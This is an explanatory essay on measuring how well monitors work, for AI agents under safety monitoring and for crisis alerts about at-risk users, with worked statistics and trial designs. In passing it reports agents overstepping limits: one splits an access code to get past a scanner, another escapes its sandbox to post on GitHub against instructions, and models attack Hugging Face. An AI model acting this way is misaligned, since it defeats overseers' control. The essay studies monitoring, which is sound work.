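If the audit covers half of the runs near the cut-off and 3% of the rest, each harmful run it finds counts as 2 in the first group and about 33 in the second. This works well if most of the harmful runs the monitor misses score just below the cut-off. But if the monitor can't detect some kind of harm, runs with that harm will have low scores, and an audit that samples few low-scoring runs will probably not find them.

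Reviewers' mistakes can also distort the recall estimate. If they wrongly call one in 5,000 harmless runs harmful, a 5% audit will find about one miss that didn't happen, which becomes 20 when scaled up to all unflagged runs. The effect of overlooking harm depends on whether reviewers overlook it equally in flagged and unflagged runs. If they recognise only half of the harmful runs in each group, the true numbers are 200 caught and 80 missed, and recall is still 71%. If they recognise all the harmful flagged runs but only half of the harmful unflagged ones, recall is 56%. The second case seems more likely, because harm that the monitor missed may also be hard for a person to spot.

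It may fool another model as well. Readers of the March account asked whether a model could be trusted to report on copies of itself. OpenAI's staff replied that they checked each run several times with different monitors, including older models. This should help if the monitors miss different things, but finding out whether they do would require an audit by someone who can recognise what they all miss.

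### Alert counts and the share confirmed

A developer might present a rising number of alerts as proof that its monitor is working, or a falling number as proof that its agents are becoming safer. The expected number is

alerts = runs monitored × [harm rate × recall + (1 − harm rate) × false positive rate]

In the example, 900 of the 1,000 alerts are false alarms, so halving the number of harmful runs from 140 to 70 would reduce the number of alerts only to about 950. Doubling the number of monitored runs would raise the number of alerts to 2,000 even if no agent behaved any worse.

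The number of alerts rises when a developer extends monitoring to activity that nobody was watching before. OpenAI, for example, now monitors every reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. New models also change the number. OpenAI found that earlier models usually gave up when a security restriction blocked them, whereas a newer one kept trying, so the same monitor would raise more alerts for the newer model.

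In the example, reviewers confirm 10% of alerts. A developer could raise that share to 50% by moving the cut-off so that the monitor flags only 100 runs, 50 of them harmful. The monitor would then look five times as accurate but miss 90 harmful runs instead of 40. Even with the same monitor and cut-off, the share would also rise if staff began giving agents riskier work, because more of the flagged runs would be harmful.

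The share of alerts confirmed as correct can depend on who checks them. One of OpenAI's monitors can pause a session and ask the user to check, and the user can let the agent continue if the alert was false. Users who want their work finished may be quick to call an alert false. If a developer calculated the share from those decisions, it would partly reflect how impatient the users were.

### Agreement with employees' reports

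In March OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged everything employees had reported independently, as well as behaviour they had not reported. A reader objected that employees' reports were "a pretty low bar" and asked how OpenAI had tested the monitor against attacks designed to evade it.

Employees tend to report cases that are easy to notice, and a monitor probably catches those same cases easily. Suppose employees report 20 blatant cases among the 140 harmful runs in the example, and the monitor catches all 20. It then agrees with 100% of the employees' reports, though its recall across all 140 runs is 71%.

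Ecologists use a similar overlap to estimate how many animals live in an area. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. If the monitor and the employees found harmful runs independently, the same method would give

total harmful runs = (found by monitor × found by employees) ÷ found by both = (100 × 20) ÷ 20 = 100

This implies that the monitor missed no harmful runs, when it missed 40. The method fails because the harmful runs that employees notice are not a random sample of all harmful runs.

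OpenAI's staff answered that a model would first have to think of an attack, and that the monitor would probably see it planning one, because current models seemed unable to control what they wrote in their reasoning. They added that testing the monitor with their own attacks was a high priority. An incident OpenAI described in July supports the first part of this answer. A security scanner had blocked an agent from using an access code, so the agent split the code into two pieces and put them back together later. It wrote in its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner. But developers are most likely to discover incidents in which agents state their intentions, so a collection of discovered incidents will make agents look more candid than they are.

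### Fewer incidents after a new safeguard

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. But the instructions for the public project it was working on were to post results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted its results on GitHub.

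After incidents like this, OpenAI paused access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and gave users more control. It also added a monitor that evaluated the whole sequence of an agent's actions rather than each action separately. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity.

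The improvement could be real but smaller than it looks. If the replayed incidents were mostly ones the old safeguards had missed, the old safeguards would necessarily do badly on them. Suppose an old monitor catches 60% of all incidents, and a developer replays only those it missed. A new monitor that also catches 60% overall, but whose misses are unrelated to the old one's, would catch about 60% of the replayed incidents, while the old one would catch none. OpenAI had also used the failures it observed to design the new tests, so similar incidents would be easier to catch than new kinds.

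OpenAI notes that a replayed agent doesn't always repeat the same misaligned actions, partly because of chance and partly because the company can't rebuild each situation exactly. Replaying every situation many times with both the old and the new safeguards would deal with the problem of chance.

The severity ratings also call for some caution. One miss rated low-severity was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command timed out before it could run. A rating that takes such luck into account is less useful for predicting what the safeguards would let through next time.

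OpenAI restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. This is weak evidence that the safeguards worked, because so short a period could easily have passed without an incident anyway. If serious incidents had previously happened about once a month, the chance of a month without one would be 37% even if the safeguards had no effect, and 61% with half as much use.

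Limited access can also change the kind of work that agents do. In the invented figures below, the new safeguard has no effect.

| | Long runs | Harmful | Short runs | Harmful | All harmful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20,000 | 100 | 80,000 | 40 | 140 |
| After | 5,000 | 25 | 80,000 | 40 | 65 |

The number of harmful runs falls by more than half, and the overall rate falls from 0.14% to 0.08%. But the harmful rate stays at 0.5% for long runs and 0.05% for short ones. The improvement comes entirely from running fewer long tasks, much as better-prepared students could have raised grades at Purdue without any help from Course Signals. Comparing long runs only with other long runs would remove this error, but not an error caused by a change of model.

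Even if harm really fell, it would be hard to credit monitoring, because OpenAI introduced several safeguards at once. SecurityWeek reported in August 2026 that the company had strengthened its sandboxes, tightened network boundaries, added a new monitoring system and paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Any of the first three changes could reduce incidents, and the pause would reduce them because fewer agents were running. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, likewise combines training, sandboxes, blocking and monitoring. Using several safeguards is sensible when each has weaknesses, but then the record can't show how much each one contributes. Bengio and colleagues add that AI models and products change so quickly that researchers struggle to collect systematic data on how well safeguards work in practice.

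In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the decision to take the model down but argued that a developer that patches each new failure is "sitting on a time bomb", while one that uses incidents to find the underlying problem may solve it. Incident counts can't distinguish the two kinds of developer, since both would see fewer of the failures they already knew about.

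A reassuring record also applies only to the uses the developer examined. In the same month as OpenAI's reassuring report, its models broke out of an internal test environment during cybersecurity evaluations and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The report concerned the restored access to long-running models, so the attack doesn't contradict it. The evaluations ran separately, with certain safeguards switched off so that OpenAI could measure the models' capabilities.

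In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI says that the safeguards it uses in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. They may well have, but they might not have detected it in time to stop it. The claim also needs a false positive rate, because the models' assigned task was to exploit security flaws, and a monitor that flagged every cybersecurity evaluation would have detected this incident too. A better test would be to replay the attack alongside evaluations in which the agents stayed within their limits, and check whether the safeguards can distinguish between them.

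## AI alerts about people at risk

Some monitors look for signs that a person is in danger, rather than for misbehaviour by an AI model. A chatbot's monitor may flag messages that suggest the user is thinking of suicide, and school software may flag similar signs in pupils' online activity. Like an alert about a student who is likely to drop out, these alerts do good only if help reaches the person and works.

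### Alerts from chatbots

OpenAI describes several responses for its chatbot, ChatGPT, in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), and *ChatGPT for Teens*.

| Response | Trigger | Who receives it | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis resources | Signs of distress, or a request for self-harm instructions | The user | The user contacts a helpline |
| Break reminder | Long use | The user | The user stops for a while |
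| Parent notification | Signs of acute distress on a linked teenager's account | A parent | The parent checks in |
| Trusted Contact | Signs of serious suicide risk, confirmed by human reviewers | An adult the user chose | The contact checks in |

Trusted Contact lets adult ChatGPT users nominate one person in advance. When the automated monitor flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start talking to them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they are concerned, the contact receives a short message that says suicide came up in a worrying way but includes none of the conversation.

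OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for alerts sent, false alarms or outcomes for the people concerned. Comparing users who enrol with users who don't would be a poor test of whether the alerts help, because anyone who can name a trusted contact already has somebody to turn to.

In nearly half of teenagers' ChatGPT conversations in which a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or left within five minutes, according to an OpenAI figure reported in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). But conversations also end without reminders. If a chat at that stage lasts another eight minutes on average, and is equally likely to end at any moment, 46% of such chats (1 − e^(−5/8)) would end within five minutes anyway. The article mentions no comparison with similar chats that had no reminder.

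*ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT's parent notifications. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but none triggered an alert. Only accounts with weeks of such conversations did. ChatGPT also failed to give more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the institute thought necessary.

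The most quoted result, two parent alerts from 450 prompts, is hard to interpret. Psychiatrists had judged that 251 of the prompts called for a crisis resource (Tech Times UK, *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026), but showing someone a helpline number is a much smaller step than telling their parents. A parent who has had one alert also may not need another for every later message. The lack of alerts on the new accounts is more worrying.

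OpenAI replied that linking a parent's account can take several hours, because the company checks the parent's identity, and that most of the testing may have finished before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media said some accounts had been linked for over three hours. It's hard to tell who is right, because the accounts with weeks of history had presumably also been linked for longer. Testers could find out by linking new accounts, leaving them unused for a week and then starting the same conversations. This would show only whether the alert arrives, since no real parent has to respond to it.

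### Software that watches pupils' accounts

*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell this kind of monitoring to schools. Ten said they used AI to flag pupils' activity, and six said they had a human team to review it. Most of the companies give school administrators access to what pupils do online, and 12 monitor pupils around the clock, including outside school. Two said their own staff respond to crises and can contact the police at the company's discretion.

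These are companies' accounts of their own services, and they describe activity rather than outcomes. O'Daffer and Bloss note that there is little research on whether the services work. *Your Kids Are Being Watched* (Jackson, 2026), a blog post hostile to the software, cites a 2023 study by RAND, a research organisation, that found little evidence that such tools prevent youth suicide. It also cites a finding by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that one product, GoGuardian, produces more false alarms than correct alerts. That alone wouldn't show that a monitor is bad, because false alarms can easily outnumber correct alerts when the harm is rare.

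### The Koko trial

The best-known experiment on what to do after an alert took place on Koko, an anonymous app where people post about stressful situations and other users reply. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) describes the trial. Morris co-founded Koko.

Koko randomly assigned 39,450 new users to two versions of the app. Classifiers flagged 1,580 of them as possibly in crisis, about 4% of each group, with human moderators handling the uncertain cases. Everyone flagged saw a list of crisis services, and those in the control group then used the app as usual.

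The app asked the treatment group how likely they were to use the services. Only about a fifth said "very likely". The others could choose from a menu of common worries and read a short answer to each. Those who feared that a helpline would send the police, for example, learned that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases. Five hours later, the app asked both groups whether they had tried any of the services.

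| | Added prompt | Usual referral |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged users | 775 | 805 |
| Answered the follow-up | 325 | 327 |
| Said they had used a crisis service | 159 | 130 |
| Share of those who answered | 48.9% | 39.8% |
| Share of all flagged users | 20.5% | 16.1% |

The nine-point gap among those who answered is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). The last row includes everyone by counting people who didn't answer as not having used a service, which shrinks the gap to about four points. That would still be a useful gain from a few automatic messages.

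But the result depends entirely on what users reported. The app had asked the treatment group to "be honest" about their intentions and then encouraged them to seek help, so they may have felt more pressure to say they had sought it. Also, among users who had told the app they weren't in crisis, 40.7% of those who answered a later question said they had used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of the denials were untrue, but some of the reports of using a service may have been untrue instead, or users may have counted opening a link as using one.

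Nearly 59% of the flagged users never answered. If the prompt had no effect on them, the overall benefit would still be about four percentage points. But if the prompt lowered their use of crisis services by about seven percentage points, the overall benefit would disappear.

The classifiers' flags were probably also less accurate on the app than in tests. On labelled posts, the classifiers caught 64% of crises and wrongly flagged 2% of the other posts, and 90% of their flags were correct. Those figures imply that around a fifth of the labelled posts described a crisis. On the app, Koko flagged only 5.4% of the users who posted, so crises must have been rarer there. If the classifiers caught crises and wrongly flagged other posts at the same rates as in tests, about a third of their flags on the app would be false. When asked, 34.5% of flagged users said they weren't in crisis or had been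 writing about someone else. The close match may be partly luck, since moderators checked the uncertain cases and some users posted more than once.

Everyone flagged received a referral, so the trial can't show whether detecting distress and displaying a helpline number helps. It tested an addition to the referral, and it measured the use of services over several hours rather than whether people were safer.

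### Later trials of the same idea

A second trial on Koko found a much larger effect. In *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023), users whom social media platforms had flagged received either the US crisis line's number or a one-minute exercise meant to encourage them to seek help. Of those who received the exercise, 78% said they had used the resources offered, compared with 39% of the others. Ten minutes later, hopelessness had also fallen further in the exercise group, by about a third of a standard deviation. These outcomes are self-reported too, and ten minutes is a very short follow-up.

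*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial that recorded what people did. The researchers adapted the Koko prompt for visitors to the Dutch helpline's website, using a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts rather than an AI classifier to identify those at high risk. The trial included 1,222 people who had severe suicidal thoughts but were reluctant to contact the helpline. A randomly chosen half received a message tailored to their reason for holding back, and the rest received general advice.

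Among participants who finished, 33.1% of the tailored-message group clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the control group (95% confidence interval for the difference: about −9 to 4 percentage points). Yet the tailored-message group rated themselves more likely to contact the helpline later, so the trial would have looked like a success if it had measured only intentions.

This doesn't refute the first Koko trial, whose nine-point gap has an interval of about 1 to 17 points, overlapping the Dutch interval. The Dutch researchers also couldn't see who contacted the helpline on another day. But the only one of the three trials to record behaviour found no gain, which is a good reason to distrust the size of the self-reported gains. There is little other evidence. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a recent review, included 24 studies, but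 only three tested messages to people identified as at risk online.

### Why a helpful alert can look harmful

Without random assignment, an evaluator might compare users who triggered an alert with users who didn't. The first group would nearly always do worse, because distress causes both the alerts and the bad outcomes. Medical researchers call this confounding by indication.

In an invented example, a chatbot has 10,000 users, 500 of them in severe distress. Its monitor flags 60% of those 500 and 1% of the rest. Without an alert, 10% of the severely distressed users and 0.1% of the others would need emergency care in the next month. An alert cuts a user's risk by a fifth in either group.

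| | Users | Emergencies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe distress, alert | 300 | 24 | 8% |
| Severe distress, no alert | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Others, alert | 95 | about 0 | 0.08% |
| Others, no alert | 9,405 | about 9 | 0.1% |
| Everyone with an alert | 395 | 24 | 6.1% |
| Everyone without an alert | 9,605 | about 29 | 0.3% |

The alerts prevented six emergencies, but people with an alert were 20 times as likely to have an emergency as people without one. In this example, comparing only the severely distressed users reveals the benefit. In practice, the 300 flagged users probably wrote more alarming messages than the 200 the monitor missed, and may have been in more danger. If their risk was 13% without an alert and 10.4% with one, the alert would help them but still look slightly harmful in that comparison. The problem would be worse for a monitor that sends alerts only after weeks of troubling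 conversations, because persistent distress may be the most dangerous kind. The Youth AI Safety Institute suspects that ChatGPT's monitor waits this long.

Comparing the same people before and after an alert usually errs in the other direction and overstates the alert's benefit, because many people flagged at their worst moments would soon feel somewhat better anyway.

### People who leave or fall silent

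A developer can't observe people who stop using its service. Suppose 40 of 100 flagged users would write about self-harm again the following week, but half of those 40 leave because the alert annoys or frightens them. The developer would then count 20 such users instead of 40 and might conclude that the alert had halved the danger. The 20 who left may be no better off and may have moved to a chatbot with no monitor.

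The Koko and Dutch trials both had signs of this problem. On Koko, 50.6% of the people who never answered the follow-up were at high risk, compared with 45.8% of those who did, a difference that could be due to chance. In the Dutch trial, 60% of the people assigned the tailored message finished, compared with 66% of the control group. That difference is of borderline statistical significance, but it may mean the message put some people off.

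Others may keep using the service and stop mentioning how they feel. For a monitor that reads messages,

recall among people in distress = share who disclose it × recall among those who disclose

If everyone in distress writes about it and the monitor catches 80% of them, recall is 80%. If half of them stop writing about it, recall falls to 40%, but the monitor's score on a set of labelled messages would not change. The number of alerts would also halve, which people could mistake for an improvement in users' mental health.

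Trusted Contact could have this effect because it is open with users. OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, says users always receive a notice if a conversation goes to human review. The notice gives them a chance to contact the person themselves, but they can also learn from it what kind of message triggers a review. Among the reluctant Koko users who answered the follow-up, 42.5% had said they didn't want the police called. They were worried about helplines, but a teenager may feel much the same about a message to a parent. None of the three trials could measure this kind of silence, because none involved alerting a third person.

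### Acting before there is proof

The argument for acting now is that the harm is irreversible and some of the help takes very little to provide. A person at risk may also tell only a chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) concerns Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Nobody can know whether an alert would have prevented her death, but without one, the people close to her had no chance to respond to what she had written.

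A rough rule is to respond to an alert if

p × e × H > c

where p is the chance that the flagged person is in danger, e is the share of the danger that the response removes, H is how bad the harm would be, and c is the average cost of the response, including its cost to people flagged by mistake. For a helpline number on the screen, c is a moment's annoyance, so even a very small e is enough. It is reasonable to show one without waiting for a trial.

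The rule gives much weaker support for contacting a family or the police. A false alarm can expose private thoughts or send police to someone's home, and even a correct alert can go to the wrong person. About 3% of the Koko users who confirmed that they were in crisis gave abuse as their main concern. If the abuser is a parent, notifying that parent could put a teenager in more danger. OpenAI's adult feature reduces these risks by letting users choose the contact and having a person check each alert. Pupils have no such choice with school software, and O'Daffer and Bloss point out that those whose only device comes from the school are monitored most.

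Checking alerts also takes staff time. In a school of 2,000 pupils where 20 are in crisis in a given week, a monitor with the recall and false positive rate of Koko's classifiers would flag 13 of the 20 and about 40 other pupils. At half an hour each, checking them all would take about 26 hours. A counsellor could have spent much of that time with pupils already known to need help. Parents and teachers who trust the monitor might also pay less attention to the seven pupils it missed. The Youth AI Safety Institute similarly worries that ChatGPT's alerts could give parents false confidence.

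A developer that acts before it has proof can still gather evidence. Koko showed crisis services to everyone it flagged and randomised only what came next, so the trial did not deny anyone a referral.

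## How to run a trial of an AI monitor

A developer should write the plan for a trial before looking at any results. Suppose it wants to know whether a monitor makes its coding agents safer. A short plan could be:

- Harm: an agent deletes or exposes data without permission.
- Steps from flag to outcome: the monitor flags a run, the run pauses, a reviewer checks it within ten minutes and stops any unsafe action, and the agent doesn't reach the same result another way.
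- Comparison: flagged runs that pause for review, against flagged runs that continue while the monitor only logs the flag. All other safeguards stay on in both groups.
- Main outcome: the share of runs in each group with a confirmed harm within seven days of the flag.
- Analysis: the intention-to-treat effect and its 95% confidence interval, for a number of runs chosen in advance.

Listing the steps makes a null result easier to interpret. TASO calls this list a theory of change and recommends one for every evaluation of student alerts. If harm doesn't fall, the developer can check whether reviewers arrived late, missed the danger, or stopped one action only for the agent to try another.

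Because the other safeguards stay on in both groups, the trial measures only what the monitor catches beyond what they catch. The people who confirm harms should not know which group a run was in. The developer should also decide in advance how much legitimate work the monitor may interrupt.

### What to randomise

| What differs at random | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
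| Whether a reviewer sees the risk score | Does the score improve reviewers' decisions? | Whether review itself prevents harm |
| Which response follows a flag | Does one response prevent more harm than the other? | How much harm the monitor misses |
| Where the cut-off lies | Is it worth flagging more runs? | The effect on runs with much higher scores |
| Which teams get the monitor first | What does the whole system change? | Which part of it is responsible |

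TASO wants developers of student alert systems to build software that lets universities assign flagged students at random, give each group a different response and compare ways of identifying students at risk. Rob Summers of TASO notes that current systems can't do this and don't report outcomes such as whether students used support services.

AI developers should find such a trial easier to run, because a monitor already computes a score and triggers a response. When a score passes the cut-off, the program can randomly assign the run to a group, record the group, score and model version, and only then respond. If it keeps that record for every flagged run, nobody can later leave out inconvenient ones. Assigning runs when they are flagged also avoids the kind of early imbalance between groups that occurred at Nottingham Trent.

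### The pretrial experiment

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the person can go free on a signed promise to return or must first deposit cash bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment improved these decisions. Court staff calculated the score for every case from the person's age and criminal history, but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not influence the case number, so the choice of which cases came with a score was practically random.

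The score changed decisions a little. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in the first year's data, the judge's decision matched the score's recommendation in about 76% of cases when the score was available and 70% when it was not. The final results, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), show a larger shift for people rated five out of six for the risk of a new crime, with the share released on a signature falling from 58% to 45%.

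Outcomes were similar with and without the score. New criminal activity followed in 28% of cases with it and 27% of those without it, and missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not differ significantly. This is consistent with *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a wider review that found such tools have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions.

Griffin and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The score may have been poor at distinguishing high-risk people from low-risk ones, and bail may change the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. If the second explanation is right, even perfect use of bail could have reduced new crime by only about five percentage points. With the 1,891 cases in the first year's data, the researchers could reliably detect only a change of about six points or more, though the final data cover 30 months instead of 12. Before starting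 a trial, a developer should check whether it can detect the largest effect the monitor could plausibly have.

The experiment also deals with a difficulty that AI monitors share. When a reviewer stops a run, nobody learns whether it would have caused harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that researchers can still compare how many mistakes two groups of decision-makers make. For reviewers of flagged runs,

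mistakes = harmful runs let through + (all harmless runs − harmless runs let through)

Nobody knows how many runs are harmless, but random assignment puts about the same number of them in each of two equal-sized groups, so the unknown number cancels out when researchers subtract one group's mistakes from the other's.

Suppose reviewers who see a score let through 9,000 of 10,000 flagged runs, and 20 of those cause harm. Reviewers who don't see it let through 8,800 of another 10,000, and 40 cause harm. The first group let through 20 fewer harmful runs and 220 more harmless ones, so it made 240 fewer mistakes if stopping a harmless run counts as much as letting through a harmful one. A developer would probably want to give the harmful runs more weight.

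This method works only if the score affects the outcome solely through the reviewer's decision. In Dane County, the people arrested didn't know whether the judge had seen a score. The judge's error rate, measured this way, was no lower with the score than without it.

### How many runs a trial needs

Suppose 1 run in 10,000 causes harm if nobody responds to the monitor's flags. The monitor flags 1% of runs, including half of the harmful ones, and responding to the flags prevents harm in half of those. In a million runs, 100 would cause harm without the response, and 50 of those would be among the 10,000 flagged runs. With the response, only 25 of the flagged runs would cause harm, which would reduce the total to 75.

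The number of runs needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the harm rate without the response and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

| | Randomise all runs | Randomise only flagged runs |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate without the response | 0.01% | 0.5% |
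| Harm rate with the response | 0.0075% | 0.25% |
| Runs needed per group | 2.2 million | 9,400 |
| Total runs the monitor must screen | 4.4 million | 1.9 million |
| Expected harmful runs, without / with | 220 / 165 | 47 / 23 |

The second design needs fewer runs because it leaves out the unflagged ones, where harm adds noise but gives no information about the response. The smaller number matters most when checking outcomes, because somebody has to find out whether each run caused harm, which is feasible for 18,800 runs but hardly for 4.4 million.

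However, randomising only flagged runs can't measure the harm that the monitor misses. In the example, the trial would find that the response halves harm, but the overall reduction is

recall × reduction among flagged runs = 50% × 50% = 25%

The developer would need to audit a random sample of unflagged runs to estimate recall. The design also misses any effect the monitor has on unflagged runs. If staff trust the monitor and start giving agents riskier work, harm may rise in both groups, and the difference between them won't show the increase. To measure it, the developer would need to compare teams that have the monitor with teams that don't.

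The number of flagged runs the trial needs depends heavily on how well the response works. If the response prevents a quarter of the harm among those runs instead of half, the trial needs about 44,000 per group.

Some researchers also recommend stricter standards. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets the significance level at 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the 9,400 runs per group to about 15,900. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend at least 95% power for experiments on whether AI helps people cause harm, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. That would require about 15,500 runs per group. Either standard seems worth the extra runs if a developer would abandon a monitor, or rely on it heavily, because of a single trial.

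A null result from the smaller trial would also be weak evidence that the response has no effect. If both groups had a harm rate of 0.5%, the confidence interval on the difference would extend about 0.2 percentage points either way, so the response might still prevent up to 40% of the harm. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which effects are too small to matter, and claiming "no effect" only if the data rule out anything larger.

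### Fixing exposure when a run enters the trial

The simplest rule is to assign each run to a group once, at its first flag, and keep it there. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a six-week Twitter trial that applied this rule to users. The trial tested a prompt that asked users to reconsider a reply that a classifier had rated as offensive. The first time a user wrote such a reply, the software assigned that user to see the prompts or not for the rest of the trial.

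Among 219,052 users, those assigned to see the prompts sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the control group's 6.20. Users who wrote more offensive replies generally saw more prompts, so comparing users by the number of prompts they saw would have made the prompts look harmful.

The trial's main weakness is that the same classifier triggered the prompts and counted the offensive replies. Users revised 22% of the replies that triggered a prompt, and some may have found wording that was just as offensive but scored lower. Before the trial, human raters had agreed with 95% of the classifier's flags, but users then had no prompt to avoid. A developer testing an AI monitor should have people judge a random sample of outcomes from both groups without seeing the monitor's scores.

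The same principle applies when one person or task produces several cases. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second pretrial trial, in Utah, where each defendant stayed in the same group for every later arrest. If a reviewer stops an agent and the user restarts the task, the developer should likewise count any harm in the second attempt under the task's original group.

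Developers should count harm per assigned run, over a period that starts at the flag. Grouping runs by how many checks they received would bring back immortal time bias. Counting harm per step is also misleading, because the response to a flag may change the length of a run. If asking the user a question doubles the number of steps but prevents no harm, harm per step will halve.

A developer who wants to know when to intervene can randomize at each step instead. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues did this in *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026), using AI agents that served simulated shop customers. Whenever an agent proposed using a tool, such as one that cancels an order, the software randomly either carried out the proposal or sent it to a stronger model for review. Longer runs contain more of these random choices, but each one compares review with no review from that point on, so the time a run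 has already lasted does not count in its favor.

The benefit of a review depends on what happens later, since another review might catch the same mistake. Sawarni and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of one review both with random later reviews and with no later reviews. They also estimated the gain from fixed policies, such as reviewing every proposed order change, and compared nine of these estimates with fresh runs under each policy. In eight of the nine, the measured gain fell within the estimated interval.

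In a second set of tasks on a simulated phone, reviewing one tool that builds timestamps raised the agent's score by 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 12.6). This result is worth testing again but is not yet reliable, because the experiment covered 49 overlapping groups of actions without correcting for the number of comparisons. Most of the work used small models and measured success at ordinary tasks, so it shows that the method is practical but not that reviews prevent serious harm.

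### When it would be wrong to withhold a response

A control group in which flags get no response may expose people to harm that the developer could have prevented. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) raises this problem for social media and adds that malicious users could exploit random assignment. If a chatbot left half of flagged requests unblocked at random, a user who sent the same request five times would have a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of getting through at least once. Randomizing by user rather than by request would stop this, but an attacker could still open several accounts. The developer should keep blocking the most dangerous requests for everyone.

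It can often compare two responses instead, as Koko and Van der Burgt and colleagues did in their trials. For example, it could block every dangerous action and randomise whether a person also reviews the rest of the run. This can show whether the review is worth the reviewer's time, but not what blocking achieves.

A lottery is also easier to defend when there are too few reviewers to check every flagged run. If they can check only half, the other half will go unreviewed however the developer chooses. A lottery might leave the most worrying runs unreviewed, so the developer could review all of those and choose among the rest at random.

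Another option is to randomise only near the cut-off, where the case for intervening is weakest. Suppose the monitor uses a cut-off of 0.90 for a random half of the runs and 0.95 for the rest. Only runs that score between the two are treated differently. These runs will probably cause harm less often than higher-scoring ones. If their harm rate is 0.2% and the response halves it, the trial needs about 23,500 of them per group. The result won't apply to runs with higher scores.

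Even a fixed cut-off provides a natural experiment, through regression discontinuity. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used this method on 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook generally hid comments that scored above one cut-off and deleted those above a higher one.

Deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking in threads with 20 or fewer comments at the time, including by other people in the thread. The comment's author also broke the rules less often afterwards. Hiding comments had little effect. A developer that had measured only the classifier's accuracy could not have discovered this difference between deleting and hiding.

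The cut-offs didn't decide every case, because users could report comments that scored below them and other systems could protect comments above them. Researchers allow for this by dividing the change in outcomes at the cut-off by the change in the share of comments deleted, as they would adjust for unanswered calls in a trial. If deletions rise from 20% to 80% at the cut-off and later violations fall by three percentage points, deletion is estimated to reduce later violations by 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 percentage points for comments whose deletion depended on the cut-off.

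The Facebook result has two limits that would also matter for an AI monitor. Deletion came with a warning and sometimes a day's suspension, so these may explain the effect on commenters. The researchers also measured later rule-breaking by counting the comments Facebook hid or deleted, which leaves out any violations its systems missed.

### When the harm is too rare

If harm occurs in one run per million instead of one in 10,000, with everything else unchanged, a trial needs about 940,000 flagged runs per group, drawn from 188 million runs. Few developers could wait for that many runs, and nobody should want a trial that depends on catastrophes occurring in the control group.

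A trial can instead measure something that happens earlier and more often, such as an agent trying to use a password without permission. If 10% of flagged runs include such an attempt and the response halves that share, the trial needs about 430 runs per group.

The developer then has to show that fewer attempts mean less harm. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend checking how well results on safe substitute tasks predict results on similar tasks before using the substitutes to judge dangerous tasks. This check is necessary but not sufficient. Absence predicts dropout well, yet nobody has shown that the fall in absence under EWIMS led to more graduates. In Dane County, the score changed the judge's decisions but not what people did after release.

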